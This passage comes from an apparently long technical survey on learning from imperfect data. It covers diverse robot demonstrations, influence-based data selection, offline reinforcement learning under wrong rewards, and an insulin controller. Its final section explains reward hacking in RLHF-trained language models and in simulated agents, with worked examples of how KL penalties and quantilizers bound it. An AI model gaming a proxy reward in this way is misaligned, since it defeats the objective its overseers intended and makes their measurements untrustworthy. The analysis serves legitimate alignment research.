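| Arrange mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Fold towels | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
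| Unplug charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

The averages are high, but the spread shows that some environments remained much harder than others. The result also depended on the policy's vision network, which had been pretrained on a large collection of pictures, as well as on the demonstrations. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on the water-pouring task, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

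A later test used a much larger model, π0.5, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The company Physical Intelligence trained versions of it on household data from as few as 3 locations and as many as 104. *π0.5* (2025) reports that each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so the versions with more locations did not have more data. Average performance on four chores, including putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as a comparison model trained on data from those same homes.

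Training in many locations was not enough by itself. All these versions had first trained on other data, including recordings from other types of robot, and without that earlier training, both the 104-location model and the model trained in the test homes did significantly worse. In a separate test, leaving out images and text from the web made little measurable difference to how well the robot did the chores, but made it worse at picking up kinds of object missing from its robot data.

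Variety can even matter more than relevance. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three samples, each 10% of a collection of over a million robot recordings. They first trained on each sample, then fine-tuned every model on the same data for four tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich.

| How the sample was drawn | Average score |
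|---|---|
| All recordings from 10% of the scenes | 0.33 |
| All recordings from the 10% of tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| 10% of the recordings from every task | 0.46 |

The sample from every task did best, even though 59.2% of its recordings contained the skills that the tests required, compared with 71.1% in the sample of relevant tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that varied scenes matter more than varied skills when the robot has to cope with changed conditions.

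Shi and colleagues are less convinced that the data must come from many kinds of robot. A model trained on one type of robot adapted to others at least as well as a model trained on a large mixed collection. This seems to conflict with *π0.5*, where removing other robots' data hurt performance, but the two studies started with different data. Physical Intelligence was adding to about 400 hours of household recordings from its own mobile robots, while Shi and colleagues had a very large and consistent collection from one robot. Data from other robots may be most useful when the target robot has little of its own.

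### Variety that confuses the learner

Kitchens look different from one another, so the policy can learn which actions suit each one. Variation in how people perform the task is harder to learn from, because the camera image may contain nothing that explains it. If half the demonstrators reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages the two paths will hit the vase.

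Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured how much of this variety a learner can tolerate. They looked at the paths that a robot's gripper takes through free space, and first removed differences due only to the position, orientation or distance of the target. Their measure of the remaining variety is:

H_G = ln(number of independent ways the paths vary) + ln(total variance of the paths)

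The number in the first term is the effective number of independent ways in which the paths vary. It is 4 if four ways contribute equally, and close to 1 if one accounts for almost all the variation. The measure settles after 50 to 100 demonstrations, so a team can check it early in collection.

To control the variety, Luo and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the gripper passed through a point to one side of its target. H_G was 2.90 with no detour and 3.67 with the largest detour in a random direction. When every run took that detour in the same direction, H_G was only 3.00, so a long detour does little harm to consistency if all the demonstrations share it.

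In experiments on stacking cubes and inserting a peg sideways into a hole, policies were trained on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. As the variety of the demonstrations (H_G) increased, the success rate often rose at first and then fell. Some variety helped the policy cope with unfamiliar starting positions, but too much left it choosing between incompatible approaches. With more demonstrations, success peaked at a lower level of variety. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, which had already been trained on broad data, success fell as variety increased, without first rising.

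Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Cube stacking again showed an inverted U, with a peak at an H_G of about 3.3. On two easier tasks, opening a drawer and placing a toy in a basket, success fell steadily as variety increased. They explain these results by how well the learner has already mastered the task. This fits the data, but they did not measure mastery independently, so the explanation could account for a peak almost anywhere. They suggest estimating mastery from the success rate on demonstrations with little variety, which would allow a proper test.

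Shi and colleagues found that differences in how fast people work can also make demonstrations confusing. Suppose one operator moves the gripper 2 cm per step and another moves it 1 cm. Starting from the same image, ten recorded actions end either 20 cm or 10 cm away, and the image doesn't show which is right. When they removed the variation in speed but kept the variation in paths, performance improved by 15%, which they estimate is equivalent to having 2.5 times the early training data.

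They regard different paths as useful strategies that a policy should learn, while Luo and colleagues found that variety in paths also becomes harmful. Both could be right if a very large collection has enough examples for the model to learn each strategy separately, but a few hundred recordings do not. Neither study tested this. For a small collection, it is safer to vary the rooms and objects while asking everyone to use the same approach at a similar speed.

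### Finding the recordings that help

Even when every demonstration succeeds, some can make the policy worse. The direct way to find them would be to remove each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy and test it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each removal without retraining, using influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

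CUPID starts with a policy trained on all the data, runs it repeatedly, and marks each run +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. For every action in these runs, CUPID estimates how much a given demonstration raised or lowered the probability of that action. It adds up these effects within each run, multiplies the sum by the run's mark, divides by the number of steps, and averages the results over the runs.

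Take two demonstrations and three test runs, of which the last failed. The effects below are already divided by the number of steps:

| | Run 1 (+1) | Run 2 (+1) | Run 3 (−1) | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.1 |
| Demonstration B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.8) / 3 = −0.2 |

Demonstration B mostly made the actions in the failed run more likely, so it is the one to remove. The same calculation can rank recordings that the policy has not yet trained on.

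Agia and colleagues matched the best existing diffusion policies on RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot tasks, using less than 33% of the data. They report similar gains on real robots. Simpler measures of demonstration quality, which don't take the policy's performance into account, sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random.

CUPID takes far less computation than retraining. For 1,600 demonstrations of 100 steps each, removing each demonstration in turn and retraining would take 1,600 training runs. CUPID needs one trained policy and, for each recorded step, a gradient, which describes how the error on that step would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters. That makes 160,000 gradients, plus 5,000 more if the team tests the policy in 50 runs of 100 steps. Agia and colleagues compress the gradients by random projection and approximate the most computationally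 demanding part of the formula. The team still has to carry out the test runs and train the final policy.

The estimate describes a small change in the weight of one demonstration, so it may not hold when a team discards two thirds of its data at once. It also depends on where the tests take place. If all the test runs use one kitchen, the ranking may undervalue demonstrations that would help in other kitchens. The marks for success and failure are themselves a reward, so a faulty test of success can raise the ranking of the wrong demonstrations.

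### How to spend 1,600 demonstrations

Suppose a team has the time to record 1,600 demonstrations of a robot arm wiping a kitchen counter, and the task is about as difficult as those in Lin and colleagues' study. It could divide them in several ways:

| Kitchens | Demonstrations in each | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | Performance levels off at about 400, so 1,200 add little |
| 16 | 100 | Performance levels off at about 800, so 800 add little |
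| 32 | 50 | About 90% success in new kitchens |
| 160 | 10 | Unknown, because the study stopped at 32 pairs |

The third plan has the best evidence, but the team should allow for some waste. About 10% of Lin and colleagues' recordings were unusable, and at that rate 1,600 good demonstrations would take nearly 1,800 attempts.

The team can also leave some demonstrations to record after it knows how the policy fails. The limit of 50 is approximate. In the experiment that varied environments and objects together, cutting the data from about 114 demonstrations per environment-object pair to about 28 made little difference. Recording 40 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens uses 1,280 and leaves 320 for later.

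How many of those 1,280 demonstrations should contain disturbances depends on the robot. An arm that moves to target positions under a low-level controller settles by itself, so a few disturbed demonstrations may be enough. If the arm stands on a two-wheeled base that has to balance, the theory supports disturbing about half of them. A hand-held gripper has no motors for a computer to disturb, so the demonstrators would have to start some runs from awkward positions instead.

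After training a first policy, the team tests it in kitchens it hasn't seen. Collecting the remaining 320 demonstrations in eight more kitchens would bring the total to 40 kitchens but, at the rate implied by the mouse task, would close only about a tenth of the remaining gap. If most failures are missed grasps or spills, 320 corrections starting from the points where those runs went wrong would probably help more. If the robot instead hesitates between two ways of wiping, the team should choose one and replace the recordings that show the other.

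It can then use CUPID to look for harmful demonstrations before the final training run. Ranking demonstrations separately within each kitchen would prevent the method from removing all the demonstrations from any one kitchen, and the test runs should cover several kitchens for the same reason.

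## How can an agent learn the right behaviour from wrong rewards?

Offline reinforcement learning suits tasks where trial and error could harm someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives adaptive clinical trials and online education as examples. Accurate simulators are hard to build for these tasks, so an untrained agent would have to experiment on real patients or students.

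Without such experiments to correct its mistakes, an offline agent usually relies on pessimism, giving low values to actions the log barely covers. Researchers introduced pessimism to prevent errors, but on some datasets it also lets the agent learn to behave well even if every recorded reward is wrong.

### Why unseen actions look too good

One way to judge a new policy from old data is to reweight the recorded runs, giving more weight to those the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This needs far too much data when tasks are long. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, and the logged actions were chosen at random. A policy that always takes the first action has about a one in a million chance of matching a given 20-step run. Yet Jiang and Xie point out that even a moderately large log holds enough information to judge any policy, because every run keeps returning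 to the same state.

Many offline methods therefore learn a value for each state-action pair, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. They build it up by linking each recorded step to the next:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, usually the highest Q among the actions available there. Using the next state's value lets the learner combine useful parts of different runs. But to find the highest Q, it also needs estimates for actions that nobody recorded.

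Suppose the cleaning robot is in the kitchen, where wiping the counter is worth 5 and the log contains no other action. The network still estimates a value for each of nine other actions. If each estimate has an independent 10% chance of exceeding 5 by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. When that happens, the learner picks an overvalued action and passes its inflated value back to every state that leads to the kitchen. An online agent would discover the error by trying the action, which an offline agent cannot do.

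### A penalty for rarely seen actions

PEVI, an algorithm for problems with few enough states to list in a table, deals with this by subtracting β/√n from the value of each state-action pair, where n is the number of times the pair appears in the log and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a pair with 400 records loses 0.05, one with 100 records loses 0.1, and one with a single record loses 1. The penalty uses a square root because the random error in an average is proportional to 1/√n. A pair with no records gets the lowest value PEVI allows.

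Other algorithms discard rare actions, penalise the policy for departing from the recorded ones, or search for the least favourable values that still fit the data. In all of them, a low value at one step can lower the values of earlier steps, because each value includes the value of what comes next. An action with hundreds of records still gets a low value if it leads to a state where the records stop.

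*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect a survival instinct, an incentive to stay, over the long term, among states and actions that the data covers. Behaviour cloning has no such incentive and copies the usual action in each state, even if the records end one step later.

Li and colleagues showed the difference on a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The log had 500 runs. In 100 of them, the agent took the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it touched the lava, which ended the run. Behaviour cloning copied the more common route and got a return of −1.19. PEVI got 0.92, the highest return possible. Its return was still 0.92 when they replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number, or its own negative.

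### Two routes and a missing reward

A simpler version of this task shows how PEVI could succeed. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the log contains two routes, with steps numbered from 0. Both routes have records for steps 0, 1 and 2. On the first, the log shows the agent at the goal from step 3 onward. On the second, the agent hits lava at step 3 and the recording stops. The learner subtracts 1 for every step without a record.

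If every recorded reward is zero, the goal route has a value of 0 and the lava route has a value of −(0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + ...) = −0.729/0.1 = −7.29. The learner therefore chooses the goal, even though the recorded rewards don't favour either route.

Now suppose the log wrongly gives a reward of −1 for every step at the goal. The goal route is then worth −7.29, the same as the lava route. Raising the penalty per missing step to 2 lowers the lava route to −14.58, so the learner chooses the goal again. The penalty must therefore be larger in magnitude than the worst labelled reward.

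Some labels require an even larger penalty. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst case gives −1 at every step of the goal route, for a total of −10, and +1 at each recorded step of the lava route, for a total of 2.71. The penalty then has to exceed 12.71/7.29, or about 1.74. If the lava comes at step 20 instead, the penalty has to exceed about 15, because discounting reduces the weight of everything after the recording stops.

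The example also depends on the goal route being the only one that continues. Suppose the team adds recordings of an agent that circles endlessly in a safe corner. With zero rewards, circling is worth 0, the same as reaching the goal. With −1 at the goal, circling is better. Only a sensible reward favours the goal. With +1 for each step there, for example, reaching it is worth 7.29 and circling is worth 0. Circling does no damage in itself, but both routes now keep the agent within the data, so the learner needs the reward to choose the useful one.

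### When staying in the data is enough

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

maximise the return under the recorded reward, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ 0

The cost c is 1 for state-action pairs outside the log's support and 0 for pairs inside it. Since the cost is never negative, the constraint allows only policies that always stay inside the support.

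The proof applies to every reward function that matches the recorded rewards on the logged data, including functions that can be very low elsewhere. Under each of these functions, a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy the data covers. One such function is the recorded reward minus a large penalty for leaving the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that function, so a pessimistic learner can't learn such a policy. Li and colleagues prove this for several algorithms, but they assume the learner can find a policy that stays within the data, which may be difficult in practice.

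A policy that stays in the data must also do the task well, and for that the log must meet two conditions. The first is single-policy coverage, which means that the log contains every state-action pair the best policy visits. In the terms used earlier, the coverage ratio C* must be finite. The log doesn't have to cover any other policy.

The second is positive data bias, which is defined for a set of possible wrong rewards. For each reward, some policies nearly solve the constrained problem. If even the worst of these policies, across all the rewards, falls short of the best true return by at most ε, apart from an allowance for solving the problem imperfectly, the log has a positive bias of 1/ε. In the two-route example, the only policy that stays in the data is the best one, so ε is 0 and the bias is infinite. The circling runs remove this bias unless every wrong reward in the set still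 favours the goal.

Recordings of an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, because an agent that stays within the data acts optimally. Recordings of poor policies can also have a positive bias if bad runs end early and long runs are good. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. It commonly arises when a person or a safety system stops a run before something goes wrong.

Good demonstrators don't guarantee a positive bias. Suppose an expert makes a terrible choice in 1% of kitchens. A behaviour-cloning robot would copy that choice about 1% of the time. An offline learner with a wrong reward might make it every time, because the choice appears in the data and earns a higher reward than the alternatives.

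Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because, given single-policy coverage and enough pessimism, it can learn a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data has a positive bias. This is a practical case of Skalse and colleagues' result that a wrong reward can be harmless within a restricted set of policies. An online agent has no such restriction, so its reward must rank good and bad behaviour correctly far beyond any recorded data.

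### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

To see how common positive bias is, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those they used for tuning. They used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and created data for 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. They trained agents on the true rewards, on zero rewards, on random rewards between 0 and 1, and on the true rewards with the sign reversed.

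They tested five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The decision transformer predicts actions given a requested return and does not explicitly maximise reward.

The D4RL datasets come from three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and HalfCheetah. The hopper's true reward gives 1 point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated version penalizes the hopper for staying up and rewards it for moving backwards.

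The table shows ATAC's scores on eight of the datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from the policies that arose during training, and "medium-expert" from both a partly trained policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
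| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
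| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC did better with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. ATAC's policies stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward and for at least 997 of a possible 1,000 with each wrong reward. In this dataset, a run's score was almost proportional to its length, so a policy that avoided falling also moved forward well.

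In Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behaviour cloning. Each dataset had 10 runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added to its actions. When the task was to insert a peg from the side, behaviour cloning succeeded in 58% of tests with new goals, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards. When the task was to open a drawer, however, behaviour cloning succeeded in 88% of tests, while ATAC succeeded in 72% with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards.

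Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose how pessimistic the agents should be, which a team without a true reward couldn't do. For each dataset and type of reward, they tried up to four levels of pessimism, kept the one with the best true score, and trained new agents at that level for the final results. (The decision transformer has no such setting.) For ATAC on D4RL, the most pessimistic setting was best on 4 of the 15 datasets with the true reward, but on 11 with the negated one. This fits the example with two routes, where a misleading reward requires a larger penalty. The reported scores are for well-chosen levels of pessimism, so a team that has to guess the level may do worse.

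### Where the reward still mattered

HalfCheetah can't end a run early by falling, so every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps and there is no length bias. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than the policy that produced the data or behaviour cloning. On the medium-expert data, ATAC scored between 41.0 and 46.4, far below behaviour cloning's 67.9. Runs in this dataset score from about 0 to nearly 100, but they all last equally long, so pessimism doesn't steer the learner towards the good ones. The expert data has no length bias either, but every run in it is good, and wrong rewards did almost no harm.

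The medium-replay datasets for the other two robots also contain many ways to survive. ATAC still did better than behaviour cloning there, but fell well short of its scores with the true reward. PSPI policies trained on the medium-replay hopper data with negated rewards stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every test, but scored only 31.0. Those trained with the true reward stayed upright just as long and scored 101.4. The wrong-reward policies had apparently learned to stay upright with little forward movement, much like the agent that circles in a safe corner.

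Li and colleagues conclude that when good rewards are unavailable, more varied data can make an offline agent worse. Variety helped in the factory-scheduling experiments described earlier, but there the reward matched the real objective. A team that distrusts its reward therefore has a reason to limit the variety of its logged data, even though the best policy it could learn from a correct reward would then be somewhat worse.

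CQL failed more abruptly. On the medium walker2d data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward, but 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random ones and 14.5 with negated ones. It also collapsed on the medium-replay data and mostly collapsed on the medium-expert data. On the expert data, it scored about 108 with every reward. IQL was less fragile but often did worse than ATAC. Li and colleagues do not prove that either algorithm is pessimistic enough, which might explain the difference. However, their treatment of falls also affected these results.

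### What happens at the end of a recording

When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they deleted the last record of every hopper and walker2d run that ended in a fall. Offline algorithms treat a final state as one that lasts forever. If a fall is recorded as a final state, lying on the ground counts as staying within the data, and pessimism no longer discourages falling. With the record deleted, falling takes the robot outside the data, which pessimism discourages.

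The agents with wrong rewards therefore differed from the ordinary agents in two ways. To separate them, Li and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward after deleting the falls:

| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| ATAC, hopper medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
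| CQL, walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CQL, walker2d medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| IQL, walker2d medium-expert | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 |

Most of ATAC's improvement on the random hopper data came from deleting the falls rather than from the zero reward. CQL collapsed on walker2d and did no better with the correct reward on the same data, so its failures there are poor evidence about wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training becomes unstable without final states.

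For Meta-World, Li and colleagues instead ended a run as soon as the arm reached its goal and marked the goal as a final state, so success counted as lasting forever. Unsuccessful runs timed out after 500 steps. In the original tasks, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or not, and they say that such data generally has no positive bias.

The agents had no correct reward, but they did have correct information about when a task was complete, since something had to detect success in order to mark it. Similarly, the hopper simulator registers a fall when the body is too low or too tilted, or a joint moves too fast. These rules provide some of the information that a reward normally would. This helps explain the results and also makes them more useful, because deciding when to stop a recording can be much easier than scoring every step. The designer still has to get that decision right,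 since changing the labels later won't correct a bad one.

### A test for positive bias

Good results on D4RL don't prove that an algorithm makes good use of rewards, because pessimism and biased data may be doing most of the work. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards too. They turn the results into an estimate of a dataset's positive bias:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

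J* is an estimate of the best possible true return. The other three terms are the true returns of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The formula uses the lowest of the three, so a high return for one agent can't make up for a low return for another. If even the lowest return reaches J*, the denominator is zero and the estimated bias is infinite.

For illustration, we can treat the normalised scores as returns and set J* to 100. On the medium hopper data, ATAC's lowest score with a wrong reward was 91.5, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, its lowest score was 41.0, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 41.0), or about 1.7. An agent whose lowest score was 0 would have an estimate of 1.

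The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the medium walker2d data, ATAC's lowest score was 72.7, which gives an estimate of 3.7, while CQL's was 1.2, which gives an estimate of 1.01. A low estimate can therefore mean that the data has little positive bias or that the algorithm failed to use it.

A high estimate isn't a guarantee either, because the test uses only three wrong rewards (zero, random and negated), while the definition of positive bias requires good behaviour under every reward in a chosen set. A realistic faulty reward might favour a bad run that none of these three favours. A team could make the test more demanding by adding faulty rewards that resemble mistakes it might make, but it would still need a trustworthy way to measure true performance, at least for the tests.

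### Deleting unsafe records

The same theory suggests a simple way to train safer agents. If the logged data covers only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely reach an unsafe state, whatever the reward. The demonstrators needn't have always behaved safely, because the designer can delete their unsafe records before training.

Suppose the cleaning robot sometimes drove too close to the stairs, and the team deletes those records. The log may still show the turn that took the robot towards the stairs. A behaviour-cloning robot could copy that turn, since it looks like any other recorded action. A pessimistic learner gives the turn a low value because the records stop soon afterwards.

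Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which agents incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every record with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI, unmodified, on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which was trained on all the data and given the acceptable level of cost.

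Under the benchmark, an agent is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. Based on the rounded averages, ATAC met this standard on 9 of the 16 datasets, PSPI on 6 and the specialised algorithms on 7. But ATAC often earned less reward. On one object-pushing task, it earned 0.18 at a cost of 0.51, while the specialised algorithm earned 0.33 at a cost of 0.86.

Deleting records failed badly on the four datasets where the agent has to move in a circle. ATAC's costs there ranged from 2.79 to 5.96, compared with 0.69 to 2.53 for the specialised algorithms. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since most other methods struggled too. They call the results preliminary, and each comes from only three training runs. A team that deletes unsafe records should still measure how safely the agent behaves, because the log may contain too few examples of any one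 safe policy for the agent to learn it.

### Keeping patient preferences within limits

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to insulin control, using a reward that comes from people who may make mistakes. It introduces PAINT, a controller for people with type 1 diabetes. A patient draws a line beneath a chart of past glucose levels to show how desirable each moment was. A network learns a reward from the drawing, and offline reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to match.

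A literal reading of the drawing could be dangerous. PAINT therefore begins with a policy trained to minimise an established measure of medical risk, and penalises departures from it. For each recorded state s, it chooses a dose π(s) that makes this quantity as large as possible:

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_safe(s))²

Q is the value the controller estimates from the patient's preferences, and π_safe(s) is the safe policy's dose. The patient can adjust λ with a slider. If each extra unit of insulin raises Q by k, the best departure from the safe dose is λk/2 units. Doubling λ doubles the departure, but so does a preference twice as strong.

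Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three simulated patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child) with simulated preferences. They compared it with the type of controller common in commercial devices. PAINT reached every glucose target they set, with lower risk in six of the seven settings. They also report that its benefits persisted when the preference labels contained errors.

The safe policy limited the effect of a bad preference but didn't cancel it. PAINT's total risk was 20,680 on the study's scale when it had no particular target. When the simulated patient asked for an unhealthy average glucose level of 200 mg/dL, the controller followed the request and the risk rose about 65%, to 34,190.

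This is weaker evidence for learning from wrong rewards than the experiments with zero and negated labels, because a correct reward had already shaped the safe policy. But it shows another way to use pessimism when the reward is doubtful. A log may include both good and bad doses, whereas PAINT keeps the controller near one policy that its designers consider safe. Language-model developers often keep later training close to a base policy in a similar way.

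### When the data favours the wrong behaviour

Li and colleagues caution that a dataset's bias can also work against the designer, in which case offline reinforcement learning will not produce the right behaviour even with the right reward.

A small change to the example with two routes shows this. Suppose the team stops recording when the agent reaches the goal but forgets to mark the goal as a final state, and the log also contains the agent that circles in a corner. The reward is correct and gives 1 point for the last step before the goal. That point is worth 0.81 after discounting, but the missing records from step 3 onwards subtract 7.29, so the goal route totals −6.48. Circling is worth 0, so the learner chooses it.

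This is consistent with the claim that a correct reward is enough, because that claim assumes single-policy coverage, and the log no longer shows the best policy continuing after it reaches the goal. Checking coverage therefore includes checking how recordings end. Reducing the pessimism would help in this example, since any penalty below about 0.11 per missing step makes the goal route better again, but a penalty that weak would also protect less against errors about actions the log doesn't contain.

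Li and colleagues see the same risk with social biases. An agent that stays close to its data may reproduce the racial or gender biases of the people whose decisions the data records, and changing the reward labels may not correct this. If the data contains no examples of a group being treated fairly, a pessimistic learner will assign fair treatment a low value, however high its reward. Li and colleagues recommend that teams collect data more thoughtfully and publish how they collected and cleaned it, so that others can judge whether it is suitable for training.

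## Does holding an agent close to its demonstrations stop reward hacking?

Many language model developers use a penalty like that of PAINT, the insulin controller, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a base policy by supervised fine-tuning on example responses. People then compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

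The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and it is most accurate on responses like the ones they compared. Penalising the policy for moving away from the base policy keeps its responses similar to those. This often reduces reward hacking but doesn't rule it out, because a policy can be close to the base policy on the usual measure and still behave very differently.

### What a small distance allows

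The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

where the sum runs over the possible responses x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if π ever does something that π₀ never does. Any finite limit therefore rules out everything that has zero probability under the base policy.

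It gives less protection against things that are merely rare. Suppose the base policy produces a certain harmful response once in a million attempts. The cheapest way to produce it with probability p is to leave the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, which gives a divergence of

p × ln(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.999999)

At p = 18%, the first part is 2.18 and the second is −0.16, for a total of about 2 nats. A policy with a budget of 2 nats can therefore give the harmful response at most about 18% of the time. If the base policy produces the response once in a billion attempts, the same budget still allows about 11%. Making a response a thousand times rarer in the base policy adds little safety because the first part depends only on the logarithm of that rarity. To keep the one-in-a-million response below 1%, the budget would have to be about 0.08 nats.

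RLHF usually has no fixed budget. Training instead maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the base policy gives an honest answer 99% of the time, with a score of 1, and a hack 1% of the time, with a score of 3. With β = 1, the best policy hacks 7% of the time. With β = 0.25, it hacks 97% of the time. A hack with a high enough score can outweigh any fixed β, and developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note.

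### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Quantilizers limit the agent more strictly. Jessica Taylor proposed them while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract of her paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the base policy. It copies the base policy when q = 1, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy ever takes.

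Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy picks at random from 1,000 plans, one of which floods the kitchen and does £1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is £1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. If the flood is among them, its probability rises from 0.1% to 1% and the expected damage rises to £10. The expected damage can't rise further, because no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. In general, expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 0.001, the robot always follows the highest-scoring plan, and if that is the flood, the expected damage is £1,000.

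This bound is much tighter than a KL budget of the same size. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its base policy, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 100,000. Other policies within 2.3 nats of the base policy could raise it to about 20%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He treated the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If there is a limit to how much the hidden part can add, quantilizers offer the best worst-case guarantee. If there is no limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because large benefits in some demonstrations can offset large harms in others. For example, suppose the hidden part is −90 for the tenth of demonstrated actions with the highest proxy scores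 and +10 for the rest. It averages zero across the demonstrations, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from that tenth and loses 90 every time.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them by behaviour cloning on the best-scoring demonstrations. In the hopper task, the proxy reward was forward lean, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but only the hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes an exact base policy, but Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the best 1% was about four games.

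Random choice can help when the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8, and this is accurate for all but five, which have a true reward of 0, the agent's choices have an average true reward of at least 0.76. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in one of the five.

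*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trustworthy base policy would come from and how a designer should choose q. Lowering q appears to improve performance but raises the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A designer who sees only the proxy reward gets no warning.

### When the base policy is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that training the base policy on recordings of trustworthy people isn't enough to stop reward hacking, because the agent stays close to a learned imitation of those people rather than to their actual behaviour.

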